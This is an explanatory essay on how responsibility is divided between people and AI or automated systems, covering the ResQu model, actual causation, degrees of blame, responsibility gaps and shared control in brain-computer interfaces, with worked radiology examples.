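*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints H(X,Y) − H(Y) in the formula as H(X,Y) − H(X). The misprint makes no difference in this example, because H(X) and H(Y) are equal. If the program marked only 10% of films and the radiologist decided by tossing a coin, her share would be 100% by the correct formula but 47% by the misprinted one.

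### Independence is not good judgment

The share measures how independent the user's actions are of the program's output, regardless of their quality. A radiologist who ignores the program and tosses a coin therefore scores 100%, while one who always does the opposite of what it recommends scores 0%.

Her share also depends on how often the program marks a film. Suppose it marks only 2% of films, and she again follows it on 99% of marked films and 99% of unmarked ones. Out of 10,000 films she orders 296 scans, 98 of them for unmarked films, and her share is about 42% instead of 8%. Two departments' shares are therefore hard to compare unless their programs mark films about equally often.

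A more serious problem is agreement that the program did not cause. Suppose half the films show a tumour, and the radiologist and the program each classify 90% of films correctly, with unrelated errors. She never looks at the program's output. They still agree on 82% of films, because both respond to whether a tumour is present, and her share is calculated as 68% when it should be 100%. Such agreement can be high in practice, as it was between the doctors and the AI suggestions hidden from them in the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues.

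*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a method that divides the information two sources give about a result into what each gives alone, the overlap that both give (*redundant* information), and what only the two together give (*synergistic* information). When a tumour is obvious to both the radiologist and the program, their readings give redundant information. A rule that sends a film to a second reader whenever the two disagree produces synergistic information, because predicting where the film will go requires both readings.

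In these terms, the user's share in the ResQu model contains her unique information, the synergistic information and any randomness in her choices. All the redundant information is credited to the system. The decomposition cannot readily replace the ResQu measure, because it has only three equations for four unknowns and researchers disagree about how to define redundancy. To use it, a hospital would also need to know what the radiologist thought before she saw the mark.

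Another approach is to measure how useful the decisions are. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates the share of the possible benefit one could get from knowing only what a person or an AI decided, with a coin toss scoring zero. In a task on videos of faces, the share was about 65% for the AI's predictions, 15% for people's unaided decisions and 30% for the decisions people made with the AI's help.

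### What share should a good user have?

Douer and Meyer also calculate the share of an ideal user, who knows how accurate the system is and combines its output with her own evidence as well as possible. They use *signal detection theory*, which describes how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence is uncertain.

Suppose a radiologist rates how suspicious each spot looks. She rates tumours higher than harmless spots on average, but the bell curves of the two sets of ratings overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is her *detection sensitivity*, written *d′* (not the sensitivity that screening studies report). At a *d′* of 0 she is guessing. If she calls every spot rated above the midpoint between the two averages a tumour, she is right 69% of the time at a *d′* of 1 and 87% at 2.3.

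The user's best cutoff, like the threshold for acting on a marked film, depends on how common tumours are and how bad each mistake is, so it is not always the midpoint. An ideal user has two cutoffs, lower for marked films and higher for unmarked ones. The better the program is relative to the user, the further apart the cutoffs should be and the smaller the user's share of the outcome.

In Douer and Meyer's main calculations, the ideal user's share falls below 20% when the system's *d′* is more than twice hers, and almost to zero when it is more than three times hers. If the two are equally good, her share is 60% to 80% when both are weak and 40% to 60% when both are strong, because good advice is worth using even for someone who is good at the task.

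They also offer a proof that the share approaches 100% as the user's *d′* becomes much greater than the system's. The claim is not true in general, because the proof treats a user who ignores the system as statistically independent of it. For example, if 40% of cases are positive and the system has a *d′* of 2.3, a user who is always right and never looks at the system has a share of only about 55%, since a good system will often agree with her.

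The model assigns the same share to an operator who must approve each strike (in the loop) and one who can only abort it (on the loop), because both combine the same information and have the final word. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two roles is not always as large as people think. However, the model leaves out time, and an operator with ten seconds to abort may miss her chance.

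Being in the loop does not guarantee a large share either. Douer and Meyer mention an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on. This operator's share is zero, even though no weapon fires without them.

### Sorting rectangles

To test the predictions, Douer and Meyer had 60 students at Tel Aviv University play quality inspectors and accept or reject rectangles on a screen. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, were taller on average than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. They set the overlap so that half the students had a *d′* of 1 from the rectangles alone (weak users) and half had 2.3 (strong users).

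A red or green light showed whether a system had classified each item as intact or defective. Each student sorted 100 items with a weak system (*d′* = 1) and 100 with a strong one (*d′* = 2.3). The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

| User | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible *d′* together | *d′* achieved together |
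|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Three of the four predictions were within 13 percentage points of the measured values. But weak users with the strong system had nearly four times the predicted share, and they did worse than the system would have done alone. Their *d′* was 2.0 and the system's was 2.3, which correspond to roughly 84% and 87% correct.

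These students gave too much weight to what they saw. An ideal weak user would have rejected nearly everything with a red light and accepted nearly everything with a green one, with cutoffs 3.9 standard deviations apart. The students' cutoffs were only 2.0 apart. Students noticed that the strong system was better, rating its ability 5.4 out of 7 and the weak system's 3.9. But the weak users rated their own ability 4.5, not far below the 5.3 that strong users gave themselves.

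Douer and Meyer conclude that the weak users overestimated themselves. The procedure had no unaided trials, so these users also had little chance to find out how well they would do alone. Their larger share of the outcome was associated with worse decisions. A regulator who required human reviewers to have a minimum share could also get worse decisions.

Across this experiment and a second one, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, so the model is good at predicting which conditions will produce larger shares. It predicts the size of those shares less accurately, since the predictions ranged from 12% to 87% and the measured shares only from 43% to 85%.

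After working with each system, the students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Weak users gave themselves 2.5 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one, while strong users gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. These ratings ranked the four conditions in the same order as the measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. But the ratings don't establish whether students knew how large their shares were, since it's unclear which rating would correspond to 46%. A further analysis suggested that students judged their contribution mainly by how good the system seemed, and less by what they had contributed.

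In the second experiment, 30 weak users worked with two strong systems that had the same *d′* but different cutoffs. One had the cutoff that suited their payoffs. The other showed a red light much more readily. It caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones, so only about half of its red lights were correct. The model predicted that the users' share would be 12% with the matching system and 73% with the oversensitive one. The measured shares were 43% and 85%.

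The model predicts that users should rely more on their own judgment when a system's designers weigh mistakes very differently from them, even if the system is much better at telling cases apart. The students seem to have mistaken this mismatch for a lack of ability. They rated the oversensitive system at 3.6 and the matching one at 5.9, and they often overruled the oversensitive system's green lights, which were correct 99% of the time.

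### When the user changes

The formula assumes that the user and the system behave consistently over the period the records cover. If a radiologist follows the program on 99% of films in the morning and 70% in the evening, her average share for the day doesn't describe either period. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals or using only records from periods when behaviour was stable.

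The predictions for ideal users assume that the user knows the system's error rates. They also assume that her evidence is unrelated to the system's, except that both concern the same case. This may hold when an operator uses a camera and the system uses radar, but it is doubtful when a radiologist and a program examine the same film, since a faint tumour is likely to be hard for both to detect.

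*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a model for situations that change over time. The model uses the strength of causation instead of a fixed average. In the paper's test case, a system had a major influence only if it was very sensitive and the user was not. A capable user therefore keeps most of the causal responsibility while she is alert, but may lose much of it as she tires, a drop which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff". A share of responsibility measured with rested users could be much too high for users at the end of a night shift.

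Users' beliefs about the system also affect how much of the outcome they cause. In an experiment in *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants made a series of linked decisions with a system's advice. They relied on the system according to how accurate they thought it was, which sometimes differed from its actual accuracy, and mostly made up their minds at the first stage. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer adapted an earlier model to account for how users learn about the system's role, and tested it with 400 participants.

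### A false alarm at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the ResQu model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors reports that a container is empty when it still has milk in it. An operator who suspects a false alert can go and look, which takes about 15 minutes.

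The researchers calculated that 99.975% of alerts are correct. Operators estimated that their own judgement of whether a container was empty was right 90% of the time. Even when an operator thinks there is still milk in the container, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Flushing then costs about 11 shekels on average in spoiled milk and detergent, while checking costs about 748 shekels on average in lost production. The best policy is to flush after every alert, so an ideal operator has a share of zero.

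The researchers then described a fictional accident to five employees. During a busy shift, an operator flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, and the factory lost 2,000 litres of milk. The factory's own operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the finance chief all held the fictional operator fully responsible, and several said he should have consulted the supervisor. In another story, the operator went to check a correct alert, and three of the five blamed him for the delay.

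Five people are too few to show how managers judge in general, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. They argue that such judgments are unfair to operators who rightly trust a reliable system. But the operator's share of zero is an average over all alerts. A container usually takes about four hours to empty, so an alert half an hour after filling is much more suspicious than most. Under the costs the researchers use, an alert is worth checking if the chance that it is false is above about 13%, and in this case the chance may well have been that high. The supervisor was out of the room, and the operator may not have known when the container was filled. Whether he should have asked depends on his duties, not on his average share.

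### Judging one past decision

The average share can't be calculated from a single event. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use it for past decisions that a user made repeatedly. For a single decision, they add two measures, which estimate how much of the information behind the decision came from the user and how reasonable her action was.

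Their numerical example works for a radiologist. Suppose 20% of spots are tumours. The program marks a spot, but she sees strong signs that it is harmless. Going by the mark alone, the chance of a tumour would be 72%. Going by her own reading alone, it would be 1%. The correct way of combining the two gives 8%. Her share of the information is

D(combined, program) / [D(combined, program) + D(combined, own reading)],

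where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no possibilities in common. Here the distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so her share is 0.58/0.74, or about 79%. Most of the information came from her, even though the program is more accurate on average (*d′* of 2.0 against her 1.5).

The reasonableness of an action is

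*e*<sup>U(chosen) − U(best)</sup>,

where U is the expected payoff, given what the user knew at the time. In the example, a correct answer is worth 10, a false alarm −10 and a missed tumour −20. Dismissing the spot then has an expected payoff of 7.6, and treating it as a tumour has one of −8.4. Dismissing it is therefore 100% reasonable, even if it turns out to be a tumour, as it will in 8% of such cases. She can be the main source of a wrong decision without having made a bad one.

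The scores for worse options mean less, because they depend on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten doesn't change the choice, but it raises the reasonableness of treating the spot as a tumour from almost zero to about 20%.

Both measures also require a figure for what the user saw. Douer and Meyer suggest using them for cases such as the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. They do not calculate the result. An investigator might find the warning system's error rates in its records, but would have to reconstruct what the employees knew and how strong that evidence was while already knowing that the warning was correct.

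## Who caused one particular harm?

To find out who caused a particular harm, an investigator has to ask what would have happened in that case if someone had acted differently. The operator who authorises fire whenever a light comes on has an average responsibility share of zero in the ResQu model, but a bystander killed by the weapon would have lived if she had not pressed the button that time. A radiologist with an average share of 47% has no part in a harm if the surgeon never opened her report.

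### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Courts often test causation by asking whether the injury would have happened *but for* the act. Answering that requires an account of what depends on what. A *structural causal model* describes these dependencies with variables and equations. Background conditions outside the model set the values of some variables, and the equations determine the rest.

Suppose a program drafts a report that misses a tumour, and no report goes out unless the radiologist signs it. Let D be 1 if the draft is faulty, S be 1 if she signs, and H be 1 if the patient goes home untreated. Then

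H = D × S.

To find out what would have happened if she had refused, we set S to 0, regardless of why she signed, and recalculate everything that depends on it. The harm, H, becomes 0, so her signature was a cause. Setting D to 0 also makes H 0, so the faulty draft was a cause too. We have assumed that a refusal would have led to a correct report, and an investigator would have to check this.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have produced the harm anyway. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a second assassin waits to do so if the first does not. The victim would have died either way, but the first assassin still killed him. In a hospital, a duty doctor might sign any draft that the radiologist left unsigned for an hour. The patient would then have gone home untreated even if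 the radiologist had refused to sign.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) deals with such cases by holding other facts fixed. The duty doctor did not sign. If one keeps that fact and removes the radiologist's signature, no report goes out, so her signature was an *actual cause*. A further condition prevents the duty doctor from counting as a cause merely because he was ready to sign. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this definition with the NESS test from legal theory, which is much the same as the test Porter and colleagues use.

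### How much else would have had to change?

Actual causation is all or nothing, but Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a score. The *degree of responsibility* of an act that caused an outcome is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act makes the difference. An act that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

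Now suppose two doctors approve a harmful treatment. If the hospital requires both approvals, either doctor alone could have stopped it, so each scores 1. If one approval is enough, a doctor's refusal would have made a difference only if the other had refused too, so N is 1 and each scores 1/2.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), these scores roughly match how people allocate responsibility. But they can add up to more than 1, as they do when the hospital requires both approvals, so a court could not use them directly to divide compensation.

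The scores depend on the hospital's rules as well as on what the doctors did. When two breast-screening readers both miss a cancer, each scores 1 if either could have recalled the patient alone, because either could then have prevented the miss. If a recall requires both readers, each scores 1/2 for the same mistake.

The choice of model can also change the score. In the duty doctor case, the radiologist scores 1 if we may suppose that the duty doctor did not sign. But he always signs when she doesn't, so we might rule that out. We would then have to suppose that no duty doctor was available, which counts as one change and lowers her score to 1/2. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) argues that modelers must justify their choice of variables and their assumptions about what is normal.

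Another objection is that the smallest number of changes leaves out useful information. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives an abstract example that can be adapted to a hospital. Suppose three doctors approve a harmful treatment, and stopping it would have taken an objection from the consultant and at least one of two juniors. Each doctor needed one other to object, so all three score 1/2, even though no objection could have succeeded without the consultant. The paper instead uses the *Shapley value*, which averages how much each doctor adds over every order in which they could join the objection. It gives the consultant 2/3 and each junior 1/6.

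### Is failing to veto a cause?

If the report goes out unless the radiologist stops it, the equation becomes H = D × (1 − V), where V is 1 if she vetoes it. She did nothing, but changing V to 1 would make H equal 0, so her failure to veto was a cause. It scores 1, as her signature did. But the same reasoning applies to anyone else who could have stopped the report, including a technician with access to the software.

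Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this problem with the example of a neighbour who doesn't water someone's flowers, which then die in hot weather. Some philosophers think omissions are never causes, some think they are, and some think they are causes of a lesser kind. Others think it depends on whether the neighbour had a duty to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are, which lets them accommodate all these views. An omission then counts as a cause only if the situation in which the person acts and the harm doesn't happen is at least as normal as what actually happened.

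The duty-based view seems the most useful for human oversight. If the radiologist's job is to check every draft, vetoing a faulty one would have been normal, so her omission was a cause. The technician's omission was not a cause, because it would have been strange for him to read and stop a radiology report.

Duties also affect how people talk about causes. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist ran out of pens. The department allowed assistants to take pens but not professors. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant −1.2.

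The duty has to be specific, though. If it is only "don't cause harm", we have to know whether the radiologist caused the harm before we can tell whether she breached the duty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle to software: if nobody assigned an automated checker a particular check, it should not become responsible for an error merely because it could have caught it.

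### What should the radiologist have known?

People sometimes cause harm that they had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the average of the possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely the person thought each was before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

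Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with what else they could have done. The *blameworthiness* of an act for a harm, relative to an alternative, is

[P(harm | act) − P(harm | alternative)] × (K − extra cost of the alternative)/K.

The figure is 0 if the alternative is no safer. K is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger K gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, one uses the highest figure.

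In the earlier example, the chance of a tumour was 50% for a marked film and about 1.2% for an unmarked one. Suppose a CT scan would find every tumour, and the radiologist has only the program's mark to go on. Ignoring cost, her blameworthiness for sending a patient home without a scan is 0.5 if the film was marked and 0.012 if it was not. If she sends home one patient of each kind and both have tumours, she is equally a cause of both missed diagnoses but about forty times as blameworthy for the one with the marked film. If the extra cost of a scan were a tenth of K, her blameworthiness for that patient would fall from 0.5 to 0.45.

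Assessing blame for each harm separately can obscure a bad habit. If she sends home a thousand patients with unmarked films without looking at the films, she will miss about 12 tumours, although her blameworthiness for each is tiny.

The probabilities can differ from the ones the person believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading a warning about patients with heart conditions, and they use the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. The same applies to a radiologist who ignored a notice that the program often misses tumours behind the heart. If the hospital knew about the problem and never told her, the fault is the hospital's.

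Blameworthiness can also become implausibly small when several people act. Suppose one approval is enough for a harmful treatment, two doctors approve it, and each was 95% sure that the other would. Either doctor's refusal would have lowered the chance of harm by only 5 percentage points, so each has a blameworthiness of 0.05, although refusing together would have prevented the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the group as a whole and then dividing the blame among its members, but they leave how to divide it to further research.

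### When the AI should have asked for help

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies these ideas to systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and flags other cases for a human. It compares each error with what would have happened if a human had decided every case. An error is *inevitable* if the human would have made it too, and *avoidable* otherwise.

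They tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A small neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor.

| Would the human alone have made the error? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible? | Errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (inevitable) | Yes | The human | 2 |
| Yes (inevitable) | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
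| No (avoidable) | Not part of the rule | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

The human is therefore responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors. For more than half of the errors, flagging would have changed nothing, because the human would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues admit that it may seem odd to hold the AI responsible for these, but they say they are judging it by the standards of responsible AI, which require it always to consider whether asking a human might help.

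This defence combines two separate failures. The AI's wrong answer passes the but-for test, since a right one would have prevented the error, so it can be called a cause without appealing to standards. The failure to flag does not pass the test. It could still score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because flagging would have mattered if the human had known the right answer. But holding the designers of the flagging fully responsible requires the appeal to standards, and those describe the designers' duties. A breach of duty may deserve criticism even when it makes no difference to the patient.

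The rule also handles automation bias badly. Suppose the AI flags a film and shows the doctor its own wrong guess, and she follows it although she would have been right on her own. The error is avoidable, so the rule assigns it to the AI and the designers. Qi and colleagues argue that better flagging would have prevented such errors, but here the AI did flag the film. They also accept in their conclusion that a human may be responsible for some avoidable errors, which doesn't match the rule. The X-ray test could not expose this problem, because the network standing in for the doctor presumably received only the film, without the AI's guess.

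In their other test, Qi and colleagues replaced one of two human essay graders with GPT-4. American eighth-graders had written the essays about whether computers benefit society. Each grade was the sum of two scores from 1 to 6. The new grades' agreement with the reference grades was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Qi and colleagues subtracted this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522.

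That figure is hard to justify under their own definition, which compares grading with AI to grading by humans alone. Subtracting from 1 assumes human graders would match the reference grades perfectly. A new pair of human graders would presumably disagree with some of the reference grades too, and only the additional disagreement should count against using GPT-4. The test also had no flagging, so it can't show who was responsible for any particular grade.

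### When the person and the machine take turns

Qi and colleagues leave to future work sequences of decisions, which are much harder to analyse. Suppose a radiologist enters that a patient has lost weight, and the program prompts her to find the suspicious spot on last year's film. She marks the wrong spot, the program detects no growth, and she reports a harmless scar when the patient has cancer.

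If she had marked the right spot, the program would have measured the growth. If the program had shown the two spots side by side, she might have noticed her mistake. If it had suggested a CT scan, she might have ordered one. An investigator can check the first claim by running the program again with the right spot marked, but the other two depend on how she would have responded to something the program never showed her.

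Researchers already test the machine's side this way. *CausalFlow* (2026) presents a method for AI agents that fail at a task. The method tries different replacements for one step in the record, reruns the later steps, and scores the original step 1 if any replacement leads to success. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a related method for several agents. It keeps the history before a decision fixed and tries different messages from one agent.

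A score of 1 means that a different step could have prevented the bad outcome. It doesn't show that the original step was at fault, because a well-chosen late step can repair someone else's early mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that counterfactual reasoning can test a claim about responsibility but cannot prove it.

An investigator cannot rerun the radiologist's part of the decision. Her recorded answers may make no sense if the program's questions change, and if she is asked again, she will already know about the cancer. A statistical model could predict how radiologists usually answer, but she may not be typical. Chiodo and colleagues argue that even a complete log may not be enough to determine who caused the harm, because each of her answers changes what the program does next and each of its questions changes how she sees the case.

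Formal methods for sequences usually get around this by assuming we know how everyone behaves. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility when chance also plays a part. In its example, two self-driving cars reach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. They would still have crashed 12% of the time if both had braked, which leaves 88 percentage points to divide. The first car gets 64 and the second 24, because the first would have been more likely to stop.

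The calculation requires the probability of every action in every situation. It also assumes that each choice depends only on the current situation, not on how that situation arose. Applying it to the radiologist would require treating every possible exchange as a separate situation and knowing how she would respond in each.

### Do explainable systems make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues think there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for what it does. If a person can only accept or reject a program's finished result, her contribution is clear but the computation is opaque. A program that asks her many questions reveals more of how it reaches its result, because she can understand the questions and only the computation between them is opaque. But a longer exchange makes it harder to find the step that led to a failure.

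They argue for this informally and do not prove it from their definitions, and some systems seem to escape it. One example is a flow chart with published rules that takes a doctor through questions about a patient's symptoms, where each answer determines the next question. It is easy to explain, and an investigator can rerun it with any answer changed. If the doctor entered "no weight loss" but the patient's records show that he had lost ten kilograms, the investigator can work out whether that mistake changed the result. The records may even contain answers to the questions that the doctor never reached.

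A simple role doesn't always make responsibility clear either. A doctor's approval shows that she accepted a diagnosis, but not whether the machine changed her mind. In the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors often made the same mistakes as the assistant even when they couldn't see its suggestions. If the machine is opaque, the doctor's approval also doesn't show whether the fault lay in the training data, the software or the threshold.

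The trade-off is probably real for open-ended exchanges about matters of judgment, but calling it "unavoidable" is too strong. Much depends on whether investigators can rerun the program and establish what the person should have answered. A hospital can help them by recording the doctor's opinion before the exchange and assigning each check to a named person.

### Could anyone have prevented it alone?

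What people could have done is sometimes easier to establish than what they would have done. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count someone as responsible for a harm if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. They call it a *gap* when nobody could have done so and *diffusion* when more than one person could have. Their notion of a gap is narrower than the one in the philosophical dispute over responsibility gaps.

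A responsibility gap often closes when people act in order and each knows what the earlier ones did, but not always. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and then the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, the prisoner is executed, and he later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not have overruled the board. By Jiang and Naumov's definition, neither is responsible for the execution. A hospital creates the same gap if it performs a biopsy only when a radiologist and then a surgeon recommend one.

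The gap arises because the definition requires the power to guarantee a different result. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the board's refusal scores 1 if the governor would have granted clemency. This measure seems closer to what most people mean by a cause, but applying it requires knowing what the governor would have done.

Jiang and Naumov also show that checking a process for gaps is very hard in general, even if each person acts only once and in a fixed order. The problem is Π<sub>3</sub>-complete, so it is probably harder than NP-complete problems. This matters little for a radiologist, a program and a second reader, because one can list every combination of their actions, but it could matter for a large organisation.

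Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove a theorem about processes that have two possible results and in which everyone knows what has happened so far. Such a process has no responsibility gaps exactly when, on every path it can take, someone at some point has the power to secure either result. They call this an *elected dictatorship*. A radiologist who can accept the program's report or replace it with her own has that power. If she can only block reports, she doesn't, because she cannot ensure that a correct one goes out. The theorem fails when there are three possible results.

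Responsibility also changes when people lack information. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. He could have picked the other, but it would be unreasonable to hold him responsible for the result. They therefore add the condition that a responsible person must have known how to prevent the outcome. Under this definition, there are no responsibility gaps if someone on every path knew how to secure either result. Ruling out gaps requires at least that someone could have secured either result and knew how to secure one or both. A hospital can give a radiologist the final say over every report and still leave a gap if she has no way of telling which reports are wrong.

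## When a brain-computer interface acts, did the user intend it?

A *brain-computer interface* (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine, such as a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. When the machine acts, it can be unclear whether the user intended the action. By contrast, when an investigator asks whether a radiologist caused a missed tumour, nobody disputes that she signed the report. Suppose a paralysed man has a robotic arm on his wheelchair, and a cup of tea and a knife are on the table in front of him. If the arm picks up the knife, he may have wanted it, he may have wanted the tea and the software decoded his brain activity incorrectly, or he may only have been wondering whether to cut some bread.

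BCIs differ in how much the user must do deliberately. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid et al., 2019) distinguishes three types. With an *active* BCI, the user performs a mental task, such as imagining a hand movement, and the software treats the resulting brain activity as a command. A *reactive* BCI presents several stimuli, such as flashing letters, and detects which one the user is attending to. A *passive* BCI monitors states that the user does not produce deliberately, such as mental workload. A passive BCI might slow a machine because the operator's brain activity suggests tiredness, even though the operator gave no command to slow it.

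The reactive type is harder to classify. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, describes it as relying on involuntary brain responses, whereas Kögel and colleagues stress that the user chooses what to attend to. The two descriptions fit different steps, because the brain responds automatically to a flashing K, but a user who looks for the K in order to write it has chosen that letter. He has not chosen Q if a sudden flash elsewhere on the screen draws his attention to it.

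### From brain signal to movement

With an active BCI, the man begins by imagining that he is moving the arm, which takes concentration. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) reviews concerns that controlling a prosthesis this way may demand more planning and attention than people can manage regularly. If his mind wanders halfway through, the arm may go off course even though the equipment is working.

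Electrodes then pick up his brain activity. They can sit on the scalp, as in electroencephalography (EEG), or a surgeon can place them on or in the brain. Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal, but surgery carries risks and scar tissue can later weaken the recording. The hardware can also fail. In November 2026 the company Synchron paused enrolment in a trial of its second-generation implant because of a problem with the wire connecting the electrodes, which sit in a blood vessel, to the electronics elsewhere in the body. There was no known safety problem and the US regulator had not required the pause, according to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026).

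Next, an algorithm called the *decoder* infers the command from the user's brain activity. Engineers usually train it on sessions in which they tell the user what to imagine, so that they know which activity goes with which movement. But the activity that goes with a given movement changes over time, so a decoder that worked on Monday may misread the same user on Friday. One solution is a decoder that keeps adjusting to these changes. Marks reported in 2025 that a paralysed man at UC San Francisco had used such a system to grasp, move and drop objects with a robotic arm for seven months without recalibration. Earlier devices had lasted a day or two. After an accident, an investigator would need to know what state an adaptive decoder was in at the time, because it may have changed afterwards.

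Many systems also have *shared control*, in which the machine combines the user's command with its own estimate of what the user is trying to do. The estimate may come from a camera, the user's recent movements or their past choices. One simple method is to take a weighted average of the user's command and the machine's. Suppose the decoded command is to move an arm left at 10 cm per second and the machine's is to move it right at the same speed. The arm stays still if the weights are equal. If the machine's command has a weight of 70%, the arm moves right at 4 cm per second, against the user's command.

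Finally, the arm moves, and the man sees where it is going and can try to correct it. Correction helps a great deal with a cursor, which he can steer back, but not much once the arm has spilled a cup of hot tea.

### The cup and the knife

Suppose the man usually wants the cup. Before reading any brain activity, the software gives the cup a probability of 0.8 and the knife 0.2. This time, the recorded activity is three times as likely if he wants the knife as if he wants the cup. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the software multiplies each starting probability by how well that choice fits the signal, which gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the knife. The probability of the cup is then

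0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 57%,

which leaves 43% for the knife. The arm reaches for the cup. It does what the man probably wants in general, not what his signal indicated on this occasion. If the probabilities are accurate, the cup really is the better bet, so the software has made no mistake in its own terms. But a man who wanted the knife has watched the arm go the other way.

The result is more troubling if all his signals are this weak. Suppose each one points to the right object 75% of the time. A signal for the cup raises the cup's probability to 92%, and a signal for the knife lowers it only to 57%, so the arm takes the cup every time. It will be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% if it followed the signal. Shared control has made the arm more accurate but left the man with no way to get the knife. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, his signal is no longer a real query.

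He could get the knife if the software let him keep trying. If two independent signals each favour the knife 3 to 1, together they favour it 9 to 1, which raises its probability to 69%. Signals a moment apart are not fully independent, so he would probably need more than two.

The software could also ask him to confirm. If fetching the wrong object wastes 20 seconds and a confirmation takes 5, reaching for the cup at once wastes 0.43 × 20 = 8.6 seconds on average, so asking first saves time on average.

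Designers may also decide that some mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly grabbing the knife is nine times as bad as wrongly fetching the cup, the arm should take the knife only when the probability that the man wants it is above 90%, so 69% is not enough. This weighting may be sensible with a child in the room, but it reflects somebody's judgment about what the man should be able to do easily, and he may not know that anyone made that judgment.

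### AI copilots

A team led by Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested shared control with a noninvasive BCI. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the study, which Johannes Lee and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Four people wore EEG caps, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions.

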